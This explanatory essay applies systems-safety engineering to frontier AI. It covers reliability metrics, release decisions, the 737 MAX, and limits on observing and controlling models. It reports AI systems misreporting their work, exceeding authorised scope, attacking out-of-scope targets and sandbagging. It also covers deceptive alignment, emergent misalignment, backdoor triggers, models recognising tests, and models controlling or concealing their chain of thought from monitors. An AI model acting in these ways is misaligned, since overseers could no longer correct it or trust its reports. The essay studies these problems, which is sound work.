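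From these runs they calculated twelve metrics in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result on repeated attempts, robustness whether it copes with small changes, and predictability whether its stated confidence matches its results. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose quickly but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a problem.

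Their use of "reliability" differs from the engineers' definition. If an agent succeeds at a task in a fraction p of its runs, its consistency on that task is

C = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, while one that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues designed the score this way to separate reliability from ability, and knowing whether an agent will fail in the same way tomorrow is useful. But in the engineers' sense, an agent that always fails has no reliability.

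They also include safety as one of the four dimensions of reliability, whereas Leveson treats the two as separate properties. Part of the disagreement is verbal. Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" narrowly, to mean that an agent's failures have limited consequences. They leave out attacks and alignment, and point out that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user did not intend. Their safety score is

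S = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation

where a violation breaks a rule such as "do not change a booking without authorisation", and its severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1.

They list safety as a dimension but leave it out of the overall reliability score, because averaging it in would give a good score to an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1%. They say any decline in safety should count as breaking a hard constraint, which in practice is close to Leveson's position.

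The safety score has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because it is also an average. The agent that is catastrophic 1% of the time scores 1 − (0.01 × 1) = 0.99. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of its tasks scores 1 − (0.04 × 0.25), which is also 0.99. Most people would much rather use the second. Rabanser and colleagues avoid this problem when they chart violations by severity. The chart is more informative than the score, because it shows that the newest models break the rules much less often, that severe violations are rare, and that wrong charges and refunds are the most common kind.

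The benchmark is too small to show that severe violations are rare enough. Five runs of 26 tasks make 130 trials. Even if an agent committed no severe violations, the 95% upper bound on its rate of severe violations would be about 2.3%, and higher if the runs of each task are not independent. On that evidence, a company that handles a million customer requests a year could not rule out 23,000 severe violations a year. Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter requirements for agents that act with less supervision, and say that good reliability scores alone do not justify deploying an agent.

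### Two release decisions in September 2026

Opus 5.5 did best of any model on the behavioural audit but was slightly worse than Opus 5 at responding harmlessly to single requests, mainly those about illegal drugs. In longer conversations, its responses improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic released it with additional biological safeguards and with filters on hacking requests temporarily set to block more than usual. Anthropic's case for release therefore depended on the model and the safeguards together, which is a better basis than the model's scores alone.

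Anthropic's overall judgement of risk did not simply follow the scores. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the company's assessment of the alignment risk from another model, Fable 5, as "very low". By the time it released Fable 5.1, Anthropic had raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low", because recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. It had apparently learned something from a few real incidents that it had not learned from thousands of simulated scenarios. It kept the assessment at "low" for Opus 5.5, despite that model's record audit score.

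Anthropic also mentions that outside evaluators, including METR, tested Opus 5.5 before release. METR (2026) examined whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It had access for ten business days and ran its capability tests on five tasks. It did not attempt to assess alignment, so its evaluation was not an independent check on safety.

OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

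NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the same model had improved on "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task gets hard. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model would sometimes use outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. Jain said it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

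This case resembles Leveson's pressurised tank. An agent that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle will complete more tasks. The user wants that persistence when the obstacle is a broken link, but when the obstacle is a missing permission, it takes the agent outside its authority. A developer who looked only at task success would have seen an improvement. Capability and safety moved in opposite directions, so safetywashing would not have been the problem here.

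Behavioural scores have in their favour that they can stop a release, as OpenAI's decision shows. But outsiders can learn little from Jain's "bar" without knowing what rate of unauthorised action OpenAI would accept, or why. The decision also applies only to public release, so staff can still use an unreleased model inside the company, where the hazard is the same if the model has access to important systems.

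The two decisions may also differ in how much other safeguards could help. A filter outside the model can block many requests for malicious code, so Anthropic had some reason to release a model that refuses them less often. A filter that enforces the limits of an agent's authority is harder to build, because those limits change with every task and users often state them only in ordinary language. More therefore depends on the model's own behaviour.

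### Scores as evidence about a safeguard

Developers still have reason to measure reliability. The textbook chapter *Safety* sets out four steps: identify the hazards, find their possible causes, design a mitigation for each, and gather evidence that the mitigations work. Test scores belong in the fourth step. In the chapter's example of medical devices that use machine learning, US regulators want evidence that the model is reliable in offline tests, but also a clinical trial of the whole product and proof that its makers followed good engineering practice.

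The developer uses the first three steps to work out which score to collect and how good it has to be. Suppose the database agent from the release board example runs a million sessions a year and tries to delete records without authority in one session in 1,000, or 1,000 times a year. If the customer can accept one unauthorised deletion a year, the interlock may let through no more than one attempt in 1,000. By the 3/n rule, the developer can support that figure by testing the interlock on 3,000 attempts, if it stops all of them.

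Here "3,000 attempts, none successful" is evidence about safety, because the analysis identifies the hazard and specifies what the safeguard must do. The agent's rate of unwanted behaviour also becomes useful. If a new model attempts unauthorised deletions in one session in 100, the same interlock might let through ten a year, so the developer needs a better interlock or a different model. Without the interlock, the developer would have to show that the agent makes at most one unauthorised deletion in a million sessions, which would take three million tests with no such deletion.

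The saving comes from multiplying two rates, so it shrinks if the agent's most likely attempts are also the ones the interlock handles worst. Butler and Finelli argue that, for redundant software, no experiment can rule out this kind of dependence at very low failure rates.

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) want engineers to derive the required level of dependability from each system's hazards and to set out their reasoning in an assurance case. An assurance case, also called a safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They think that aligning opaque models is intractable and that developers should put their effort into external checks. But they concede that checking a general-purpose model's work will often require more AI, and they ask for checkers that are demonstrably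 more reliable than the systems they monitor. Demonstrating this requires testing the checkers, so their approach still depends on scores and on a judgement about which outputs are correct.

Anthropic has moved some way towards this kind of argument. Since February 2026 it has published risk reports that cover its safeguards as well as its models' properties. The August *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the case on misalignment into numbered claims, for example that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from other kinds of misalignment. Alignment test results support some of these claims but have little bearing on others. One claim is that Anthropic's list of threats is sufficient, which no score on a listed threat can establish.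 Anthropic also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as they grow. Either would weaken the test results as evidence, however many trials Anthropic ran.

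## Can unsolved alignment problems be described as flaws in a controller's process model?

STAMP attributes many accidents to a controller whose process model, its beliefs about the process it controls, does not match reality. Alignment researchers have a similar-sounding worry, that a developer may release an AI model believing it has one set of aims when it has another. If the two problems are the same, a method engineers already use on aircraft could help with AI. The Boeing 737 MAX is a useful comparison because investigators established in detail who believed what about its software.

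### What people believed about the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the aircraft's nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS acted without a command from the pilots, and it relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.

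On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta gave readings about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa, and 157 people died.

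Unlike the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, these accidents began with a component that gave wrong readings. But several flawed process models helped turn bad readings into crashes. The software's process model showed the nose too high, and the Lion Air pilots' process model did not include MCAS. In March 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove references to MCAS from the pilots' operations manual, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The FAA agreed, but the officials who gave permission did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee's staff could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval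 and the request.

In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international team of regulators, found a similar gap elsewhere in the FAA. The board that assessed pilot training was not fully aware of MCAS, so it could not properly judge what pilots needed to learn.

Boeing was also wrong about the pilots. It expected them to recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser easily and counter it at once, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) by the NTSB, the US accident investigator. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate a faulty sensor. In the air, the faulty sensor also set off a device that shakes the control column, along with alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Three crews faced this combination, and none responded as Boeing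 had assumed. The crew that survived was flying the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed, and had help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. He recognised the problem and told them to cut the power to the stabiliser's motor. The captain did not mention this in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know about it.

Boeing had some evidence against its assumption. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. Boeing did not report this to the FAA, and was not required to.

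Somebody could have corrected each of these beliefs. The pilots could have learned that MCAS existed from a paragraph in the manual, and the FAA officials could have learned about the redesign from a memo. Boeing could have learned how pilots respond to a faulty sensor by running a simulator session with all the alarms.

However, better information was not enough to save the second aircraft. After the first crash, the FAA had issued an emergency directive on what pilots should do, and flight data suggest that the Ethiopian crew apparently knew which switches to use and cut the power to the stabiliser. But MCAS had already pushed the nose down, and the crew had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. The power appears to have come back on about half a minute before the crash. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and the crew could not recover.

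### Six wrong beliefs about an AI model

Barrett and colleagues list six ways a controller's process model of an AI system could be wrong. Their controller is a person who oversees a system already in use, such as an employee of a company that provides an AI service. This person usually learns about the AI model from its developer, as pilots learn about an aircraft from its manufacturer, so a developer's mistaken belief can spread to everyone who uses the AI model.

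The first false belief is that the training reward matched the developer's intended goal, when it encoded a different one. Alignment researchers call this **outer misalignment**. For example, a developer wants an agent to write code that works, but rewards it for code that passes a set of tests. Rewarding passing tests usually produces working code, but an agent that can alter the tests can pass them with code that doesn't work.

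In **inner misalignment**, the reward is right, but the model learns something other than what the developer intended that earns the same reward in training. Suppose a developer rewards an agent for finishing tasks without exceeding its permissions, and in training an error message blocks every forbidden action. The agent could learn to respect its permissions, or it could learn to try anything until an error message stops it. Both behaviours would earn the same reward. In a customer's network with misconfigured permissions, no error message would appear, and an agent that had learned the second behaviour would go ahead with the forbidden action. Barrett and colleagues describe a stronger version, in which training produces a "mesa-optimizer", an optimising process inside the model with its own objective.

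In **deceptive alignment**, a model has aims its developer did not intend, detects when it is being tested, and behaves well until it is unlikely to be caught. The belief that good behaviour in tests shows good aims is then wrong. Deceptive alignment requires situational awareness, meaning that the model has some knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances.

A controller may also underestimate what a model can do. The model may have gained an ability that nobody trained it for, or it may be **sandbagging**, deliberately doing worse on a test than it could. Carlucci and colleagues would require the system to detect when a model's capabilities exceed what its safeguards can handle, but this depends on measuring those capabilities accurately, which sandbagging would prevent.

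Overestimating a model's abilities is closer to ordinary unreliability. People give it a job it cannot do, and when it fails, nobody competent is left to do the job.

The last belief is that the model will behave the same way in new conditions. Researchers call a difference between training conditions and conditions of use a **distribution shift**. Boeing's simulator tests had a similar weakness because they left out the alarms that pilots would hear in a real emergency.

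An analyst who finds one of these beliefs in a control structure would next ask what feedback could correct it. Barrett and colleagues do not match each belief with its own feedback, but some candidates, and the ways they could fail, are fairly obvious.

| Problem | Feedback that could correct the belief | When the feedback would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Outer misalignment | Tests in which the intended goal and the rewarded goal call for different actions | Nobody has thought of the case where they differ |
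| Inner misalignment | Tests that break coincidences present in training, such as an error message for every forbidden action | The testers have not noticed the coincidence either |
| Deceptive alignment | Tests the model cannot distinguish from real use, or monitoring of the reasoning it writes out | The model recognises the test, or leaves its real reasons out |
| Underestimated capability | Tests in which skilled people try to get the model's best performance | The model sandbags, or later receives tools the testers did not have |
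| Overestimated capability | Records of the model's errors in real work | Users do not notice the errors |
| Distribution shift | Monitoring for situations unlike those in the tests | The monitor looks for the wrong differences |

Barrett and colleagues illustrate their method with a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag planned bombings. The human controllers check samples of flagged and unflagged conversations, and compare the agent's flags with threats they hear about from other sources. Suppose one unflagged conversation in 100,000 contains a real plot. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged conversations would include such a plot only about 1% of the time, so the controllers could check samples for months and wrongly conclude that the agent misses nothing. The comparison with other sources is more informative because it starts from known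 threats, but the information may arrive too late to prevent an attack.

### An experiment in which a narrow lesson spread

Developers and their customers often fine-tune a model, training it further on a small set of examples to prepare it for a particular job. They usually expect its behaviour outside that job to stay much the same. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues described an experiment in which this expectation was wrong.

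The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding examples in which the answer contained a security flaw and did not warn the user about it. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, for instance that AI should enslave humans. On a set of questions the researchers had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, whose weights are public.

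Betley and colleagues then kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. A model trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned. Both training sets contained the same answers, so a developer who inspected only the answers could not have told which set would cause broad misalignment.

In another version of the experiment, the model learned to write insecure code only when the request contained a particular trigger. It then gave misaligned answers to other questions only when the trigger was present. A tester who did not know the trigger would have falsely believed that the model was aligned, as would a tester of a deceptively aligned model, even though nothing in the experiment required the model to plan a deception.

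Later work makes the effect look harder to measure. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as broad but uneven, because a fine-tuned model may answer some questions badly and others well. If one kind of question in 20 reveals the problem, a tester who tries ten kinds at random will miss it about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Zhang and colleagues also varied the learning schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well with less misalignment elsewhere, but they found no strong examples.

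More encouragingly, they could predict in some detail how aligned the model's answers to the evaluation questions would be after fine-tuning. They did this using the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a text, recorded on the same questions before fine-tuning. If this also works for other models and training data, developers could use activations to choose which questions to ask. They would presumably need some models that had already gone wrong to learn how activations relate to later behaviour.

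Emergent misalignment fits Barrett and colleagues' last category best, because the developer expects behaviour learned in one setting to stay there. An STPA analyst examining a fine-tuning project in 2024 could have asked what the developer believed about the model's behaviour outside the task it was fine-tuned for, and what feedback supported that belief. If there was no such feedback, the obvious remedy was to test the model on other subjects, which takes little effort. The analysis could have led to the right experiment, but it could not have predicted the result. Once the developer knew the result, it could discard the fine-tuned copy and keep the original, but it would not have that option if the original model had the problem.

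### Does good control require a good model?

Describing alignment as a process-model problem assumes that controllers need an accurate model of what they control. Ashby, whose conditions for control Leveson uses, seems to have proved this with Roger Conant in a 1970 paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". If the title is literally true, nobody can control an AI model well without a model of it, and a missing process model would be enough to explain why control fails.

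The theorem concerns a system in state S, a regulator that chooses an action R, and an outcome Z that depends on both. Conant and Ashby call a regulator good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. They measure unpredictability by entropy:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Suppose a room is equally likely to be cold, mild or hot. A regulator that heats the cold room, cools the hot one and leaves the mild one alone always produces the same temperature, so the entropy is zero. If the regulator does nothing, the three temperatures are equally likely and the entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

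The main step of the proof is short. Suppose that in one state the regulator sometimes chooses an action leading to outcome a and sometimes one leading to outcome b, and that a is at least as common overall as b. If the regulator always chose a in that state, the outcomes would be more concentrated and the entropy would fall. The best possible regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each state. It might still alternate between two actions with the same effect, such as switching on either of two identical heaters, but this adds complexity for no benefit. The simplest of the best regulators always takes the same action in the same state, so

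R = h(S)

for some function h. This is all that "model" means in the theorem. A passage from Conant and Ashby in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) puts it more strongly, with the claim that such a regulator "must be isomorphic with the system being regulated". Isomorphic normally means a one-to-one copy, but h can assign the same action to many different states. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) uses the looser word "homomorphic", which fits the proof better.

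The theorem is therefore much weaker than its title suggests. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that it covers only the simplest of the best regulators. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) also reports criticism of the theorem's loose definitions of "model" and "goodness". For example, a regulator that always makes the room freezing cold counts as perfectly good, because the room's temperature has zero entropy.

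The more serious problem for alignment is that the original theorem assumes the regulator already knows the exact state of the system, whereas the developer cannot see the AI model's aims. The theorem therefore cannot show how to discover those aims, or how well the developer can do without knowing them. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) also considers the theorem's premises very unlikely to hold in real settings.

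Virgo and colleagues prove a version that allows for limited information. They show that an outside observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates as information comes in. But these beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on how the observer describes the regulator. This version applies to more systems but gives less information about what a controller must know.

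A crude process model can be enough if the control is restrictive enough. For example, a customer who never gives a database agent access to live records does not need to know the agent's aims. The customer needs to know more about the agent only if they want to grant that access while preventing particular misuses.

Ashby also argued that a regulator that acts only on errors cannot be perfect, because if it kept the error at zero it would receive no information about the disturbances it had to counter. A developer who learns about a model only from its observed misbehaviour has a similar problem, since removing that misbehaviour also removes a source of information about any misbehaviour that remains. METR's worry about models that show much less unwanted behaviour is an example. Developers can reduce the problem by using other sources of information, such as tests designed to provoke misbehaviour,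 but those tests can also mislead them.

### Knowing a model's aims and changing them

The process-model description is useful when people in the control structure know different things. Suppose an AI developer's evaluators know that their tests cannot distinguish the intended goal from the rewarded one, but its release board takes a good score as proof that the system learned the intended goal. The company then has the same problem as Boeing and the FAA officials, and better communication can correct the board's belief even while the alignment problem remains unsolved. Customers may make the same mistake if they read a published score without the evaluators' reservations. Analysts who only list "outer misalignment" as a risk could miss both mistakes, because the label does not identify who holds the false belief.

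Boeing's engineers wrote the rules for MCAS, so they could have stated them in the manual. But sometimes nobody in the company has the correct belief. An AI developer chooses the training data and the reward, but it does not specify the resulting aims, and it has no established way to determine them by examining the finished model. Even if the developer published everything it knows, its customers could still be unsure what the model will do when it has an opportunity to exceed its authority.

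The contrast with aircraft is only partial. Boeing did not design how pilots respond to several alarms at once, so it needed experiments to find out. AI developers can run experiments too, and the work on emergent misalignment shows that they can learn a good deal from them. Barrett and colleagues also note that a chief executive can control an organisation of thousands of people, even though people can deceive their controllers and their thinking is hard to inspect. They concede that AI models may differ from people in their speed and in the scale on which they can deceive. Deceptive alignment is the hardest case, because the result of an experiment depends on whether the model recognises that it is in one. The pilots in Boeing's simulator may have behaved differently because they knew they were safe, but they had no reason to conceal how they would react in a real aircraft.

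A developer can also be in danger without holding a false belief. A developer who says "we do not know whether this model has the aims we intended" may be right. Leveson's framework, STAMP, still applies because it can treat this uncertainty as missing feedback. But calling it a flawed process model suggests that the developer made a mistake, when they may have reached the limit of current knowledge.

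A correct belief would not solve the whole problem either. Even if the developer knew that its agent tries anything until an error message stops it, the developer would still have to train the agent to respect its permissions, and more training might only teach it to recognise more kinds of error message. In Ashby's terms, knowing the state of a process is separate from being able to affect it. Changing MCAS was comparatively easy, because engineers could rewrite the software. Alignment researchers need methods both for finding out what a model has learned and for changing it.

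"Flaws in a controller's process model" describes one part of the alignment problem well, which is that people act on beliefs their evidence does not support. Barrett and colleagues raise the possibility that very advanced AI cannot be controlled at all, and suggest that modelling the control structure could still help designers recognise this and decide not to build it. The same reasoning applies to smaller decisions, such as whether to grant an agent some permission. If the safety of doing so depends on a belief about the agent's aims that no available feedback can support, the developer can refuse the permission without knowing whether the belief is true.

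## Can frontier models be observed and controlled well enough to enforce safety constraints?

A developer can enforce a safety constraint on an AI model only if it can tell when the model is about to break the constraint and can then intervene. These are two of Ashby's conditions for control, which engineers call observability and controllability. Around 1960, the engineer Rudolf Kalman developed tests that determine whether a simple system has each property.

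### Kalman's tests

A system is observable if someone who knows its inputs and records its outputs can work out its internal state. It is controllable if someone who chooses its inputs can bring it from any state to any other. Kalman's tests apply to linear systems, in which the state x is a list of n numbers that changes at each step by the rule

x(t + 1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

and the output is

y(t) = Cx(t)

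Here u is the input, and A, B and C are fixed matrices (tables of numbers). The system is observable exactly when the matrix formed by stacking C, CA and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ on top of one another has rank n. It is controllable exactly when the matrix formed by placing B, AB and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B side by side has rank n. The rank is the number of rows (or columns) left after removing, one at a time, any that are combinations of the others.

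Take a system of two numbers that do not affect each other. The first shrinks by 10% at each step and the second grows by 20%, so A = diag(0.9, 1.2). The only sensor reads the first number, so C = [1 0]. If both numbers start at 1, after ten steps the output has fallen to 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, while the hidden number has grown to 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2. Anyone watching the output would think the system was settling down. Since CA = [0.9 0], the observability matrix, with a semicolon between its rows, is

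[1 0; 0.9 0]

The second row is 0.9 times the first, so the rank is 1. More readings would add no information about the second number.

Control can fail in the same way. If B is the column [1 0]ᵀ, the input affects only the first number. AB is then [0.9 0]ᵀ, and the controllability matrix also has rank 1. Even an operator who could see the second number could not stop it from growing.

A sensor that reads the sum of the two numbers, C = [1 1], passes the test. With no input, two readings determine the hidden number, x₂ = (y(1) − 0.9y(0)) / 0.3. A sensor with C = [1 0.001] also passes, but an error of 0.001 in its second reading shifts the estimate of x₂ by more than 3. A system can therefore be observable in theory even when its feedback is too weak to be useful in practice.

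The operator could safely ignore the hidden second number if it shrank at each step. Similarly, an AI developer only needs to know about anything in a model that could grow until it violates a safety constraint.

Kalman's tests do not carry over directly to language models. No fixed matrices A, B and C describe how a model responds, because its response to each word depends on all the words before it. The text also grows at every step, so the state has no fixed length. Finally, the model usually picks its next word partly at random.

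Nobody can write a constraint such as "do not exceed your authority" in terms of the numbers inside a model. A developer can record and overwrite every one of those numbers in its own model, so the model is observable and controllable in a literal sense, but the developer doesn't know how the numbers correspond to the property it wants to enforce.

### Defining controllability for language models

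Researchers have tried to replace Kalman's definition with one that suits text. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) defines a model as controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting text almost certainly leads to it within a limited number of steps. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) drops the restriction to meaningful sentences because real users can type gibberish. Under its strictest definition, a model is controllable if, for every initial text and every possible output, some prompt can produce that output.

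No one could check that, so they tested only whether short prompts could make a model continue Wikipedia passages with a chosen token (a word or part of a word). At least 97% of the time, they found a prompt of at most ten tokens that produced the passage's actual next token. With the same limit, they succeeded at least 85% of the time when the target was one of the 75 most likely tokens. Sometimes four tokens or fewer made one of the least likely continuations the most likely.

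These are old models, and outputting one token is very different from taking a harmful action. But the result also shows why controllability is an awkward goal for safety. The person who writes the prompt is often a user or an attacker, and a safety constraint requires that nobody be able to get certain outputs. If users could steer a model to any output, it would satisfy no constraint on its outputs. The developer needs extensive control over the model, while other people need to have much less.

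Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, treat a conversation as a control process and estimate what a user can achieve in it. They sort the possible outputs into N groups, try m random inputs, and note which groups turn up. If

m ≥ max(N, ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p))

then with probability at least 1 − δ they have found every group that random inputs produce with probability p or more. For two groups, safe and unsafe, with δ = 5% and p = 1%, they need 368 samples. For p of one in a million, they need about 3.7 million. With a single group, the formula reduces to the 3/n rule for clean test records.

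It also shares that rule's weakness. The method disregards outputs rarer than p, but an attacker does not choose inputs at random and may find exactly those outputs. Cheng and colleagues say their guarantees hold only for the inputs, starting texts and measurements the analyst chose.

In their main experiment, they asked three small language models for stories with a given formality between 0 and 1, and told each model after every attempt how far off it was. Two of the models were fully controllable within five turns when the first request included five examples, but none was without examples. The models often overshot the target even though the feedback included the requested and actual scores. Larger versions of one model did better, but the largest, with 14 billion parameters, still missed by about 0.25 on average in a single turn, compared with 0.33 for random scores.

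These results are weak evidence about frontier models, which are far larger. One of the small models was also nearly perfect at simpler tasks, such as producing an even or odd number on request. But one finding also applies to frontier models: control over one property of the output is poor evidence of control over another, so a developer has to measure control over each property separately.

### Tests that the model recognises

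Developers learn about a model mainly from its behaviour in tests, the reasoning it writes out, and the activity inside its network. Behavioural tests are the most direct of these sources, but their results are harder to interpret when the model can tell it is being tested.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can often tell when it is being tested. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found mentions of being under evaluation in 41.1% of Astra's samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the first setting. Astra rarely misbehaved in Apollo's tests, but Apollo did not treat this as substantial evidence for or against its alignment, because Astra recognized the tests so often and Apollo had little time to run them.

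Suppose a model misbehaves in a share q of real sessions but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises a share r of the tests, the testers see misbehaviour at the rate

(1 − r)q

If the model recognises half of its tests (r = 0.5), evaluators see half the true rate and could correct for this by doubling their figure. At r = 0.99 they see a hundredth of the true rate. To correct their figure they need to know r, and counting how often the model mentions a test probably underestimates it, because the model may recognise some tests without saying so.

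Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult hacking problems in a simulated network, and in some runs Astra attacked simulated targets outside the scope of its task. Astra often considered whether the environment was a simulation. If it attacked those targets only because it had correctly concluded that the network was simulated, the test would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in a real one. AISI is running further experiments to find out whether this was the reason.

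OpenAI tried to avoid the problem by replaying 54,218 real tasks that its staff had given its coding agent, Codex, with Astra producing the last turn. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra showed signs of recognising an evaluation in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Visible recognition therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though Astra may also have recognised evaluations without showing it, which might explain some of the difference.

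### Reading what the model writes before it acts

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A second program can read this reasoning and flag signs of bad intent. For example, models that exploit flaws in their tasks have sometimes written phrases such as "Let's hack". In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe this kind of monitoring as a new but fragile opportunity for safety.

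Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why such monitoring can work. First, a model may tend to reason in writing, although training could change this. Second, hard tasks may require it to do so. Most frontier models use the Transformer design, which passes information upwards through a fixed number of layers for each token. The result of a late layer can reach an early layer only through a token the model has written. A sufficiently long series of reasoning steps therefore has to pass through the text, although the text may leave out relevant information, and people may not always understand it.

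They also list ways in which developers could lose this source of feedback. A model might drift away from readable language if its training rewards only correct answers. It might learn to write harmless-looking reasoning if its training rewards that directly. New designs might let it do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

Control theory helps explain the risk of rewarding a model for clean reasoning. For linear systems, engineers can design the state estimator and the part that acts on its estimates separately, and combining two good designs gives a good controller. This does not hold in general for nonlinear systems. A developer that trains a model to produce reasoning that scores well on its monitor is using its sensor's readings as a training target, and may improve the readings without improving the model's behaviour.

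Fourteen months later, OpenAI reported that monitoring had become harder. Astra's reasoning was shorter than Sol's and less likely to include incriminating information. Astra was also better at following instructions about how to write its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI calls this ability "CoT controllability", meaning the model's control over its own reasoning, so a high figure is bad for people who rely on that reasoning to monitor the model.

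OpenAI also found that Astra could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. This weakens the stronger of Korbak and colleagues' two reasons, since fewer tasks now require the model to reason in writing. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) requires developers making such a safety case to show what models cannot do without written reasoning, and this is harder to show for Astra than for earlier models.

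Some findings are reassuring. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra could hide the reasoning a task needs inside unrelated text. The evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told it to try. Monitors that could also see the model's actions were much better at catching sabotage than those that saw only its reasoning, and OpenAI expects actions alone to reveal many highly destructive acts. Deliberately weak work may be harder to detect because it can look the same as an honest mistake.

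OpenAI does not know why Astra gained this control over its reasoning. It is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the reasoning directly, and quite confident that changes in the model's architecture are not responsible. The architecture matters here because Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times and so allows more reasoning between written tokens. Several safety experts told Fortune they were alarmed, mainly because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

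OpenAI decided to release Astra partly because it had behaved better than Sol in alignment tests. But some of those results depend on how much Astra's reasoning reveals. In the replayed Codex tasks, OpenAI identified misbehaviour by having its monitor judge the model's chain of thought. If Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's, the monitor will flag fewer cases even if Astra misbehaves just as often. Astra had 47% as many serious flags as Sol, so the two models would have misbehaved equally often if the monitor were only 47% as likely to catch Astra. That seems unlikely, because serious cases often involve visible actions such as deleting data, and Astra also did better in tests that OpenAI could score from actions. The size of the improvement is still uncertain.

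OpenAI says that if later models show similar declines, it would probably soon have much less confidence in its ability to detect many forms of misbehaviour. It promises not to accept further decline beyond some limit, which it has not specified, without new ways to show that models are aligned. Its *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need auditing methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

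### Reading the network

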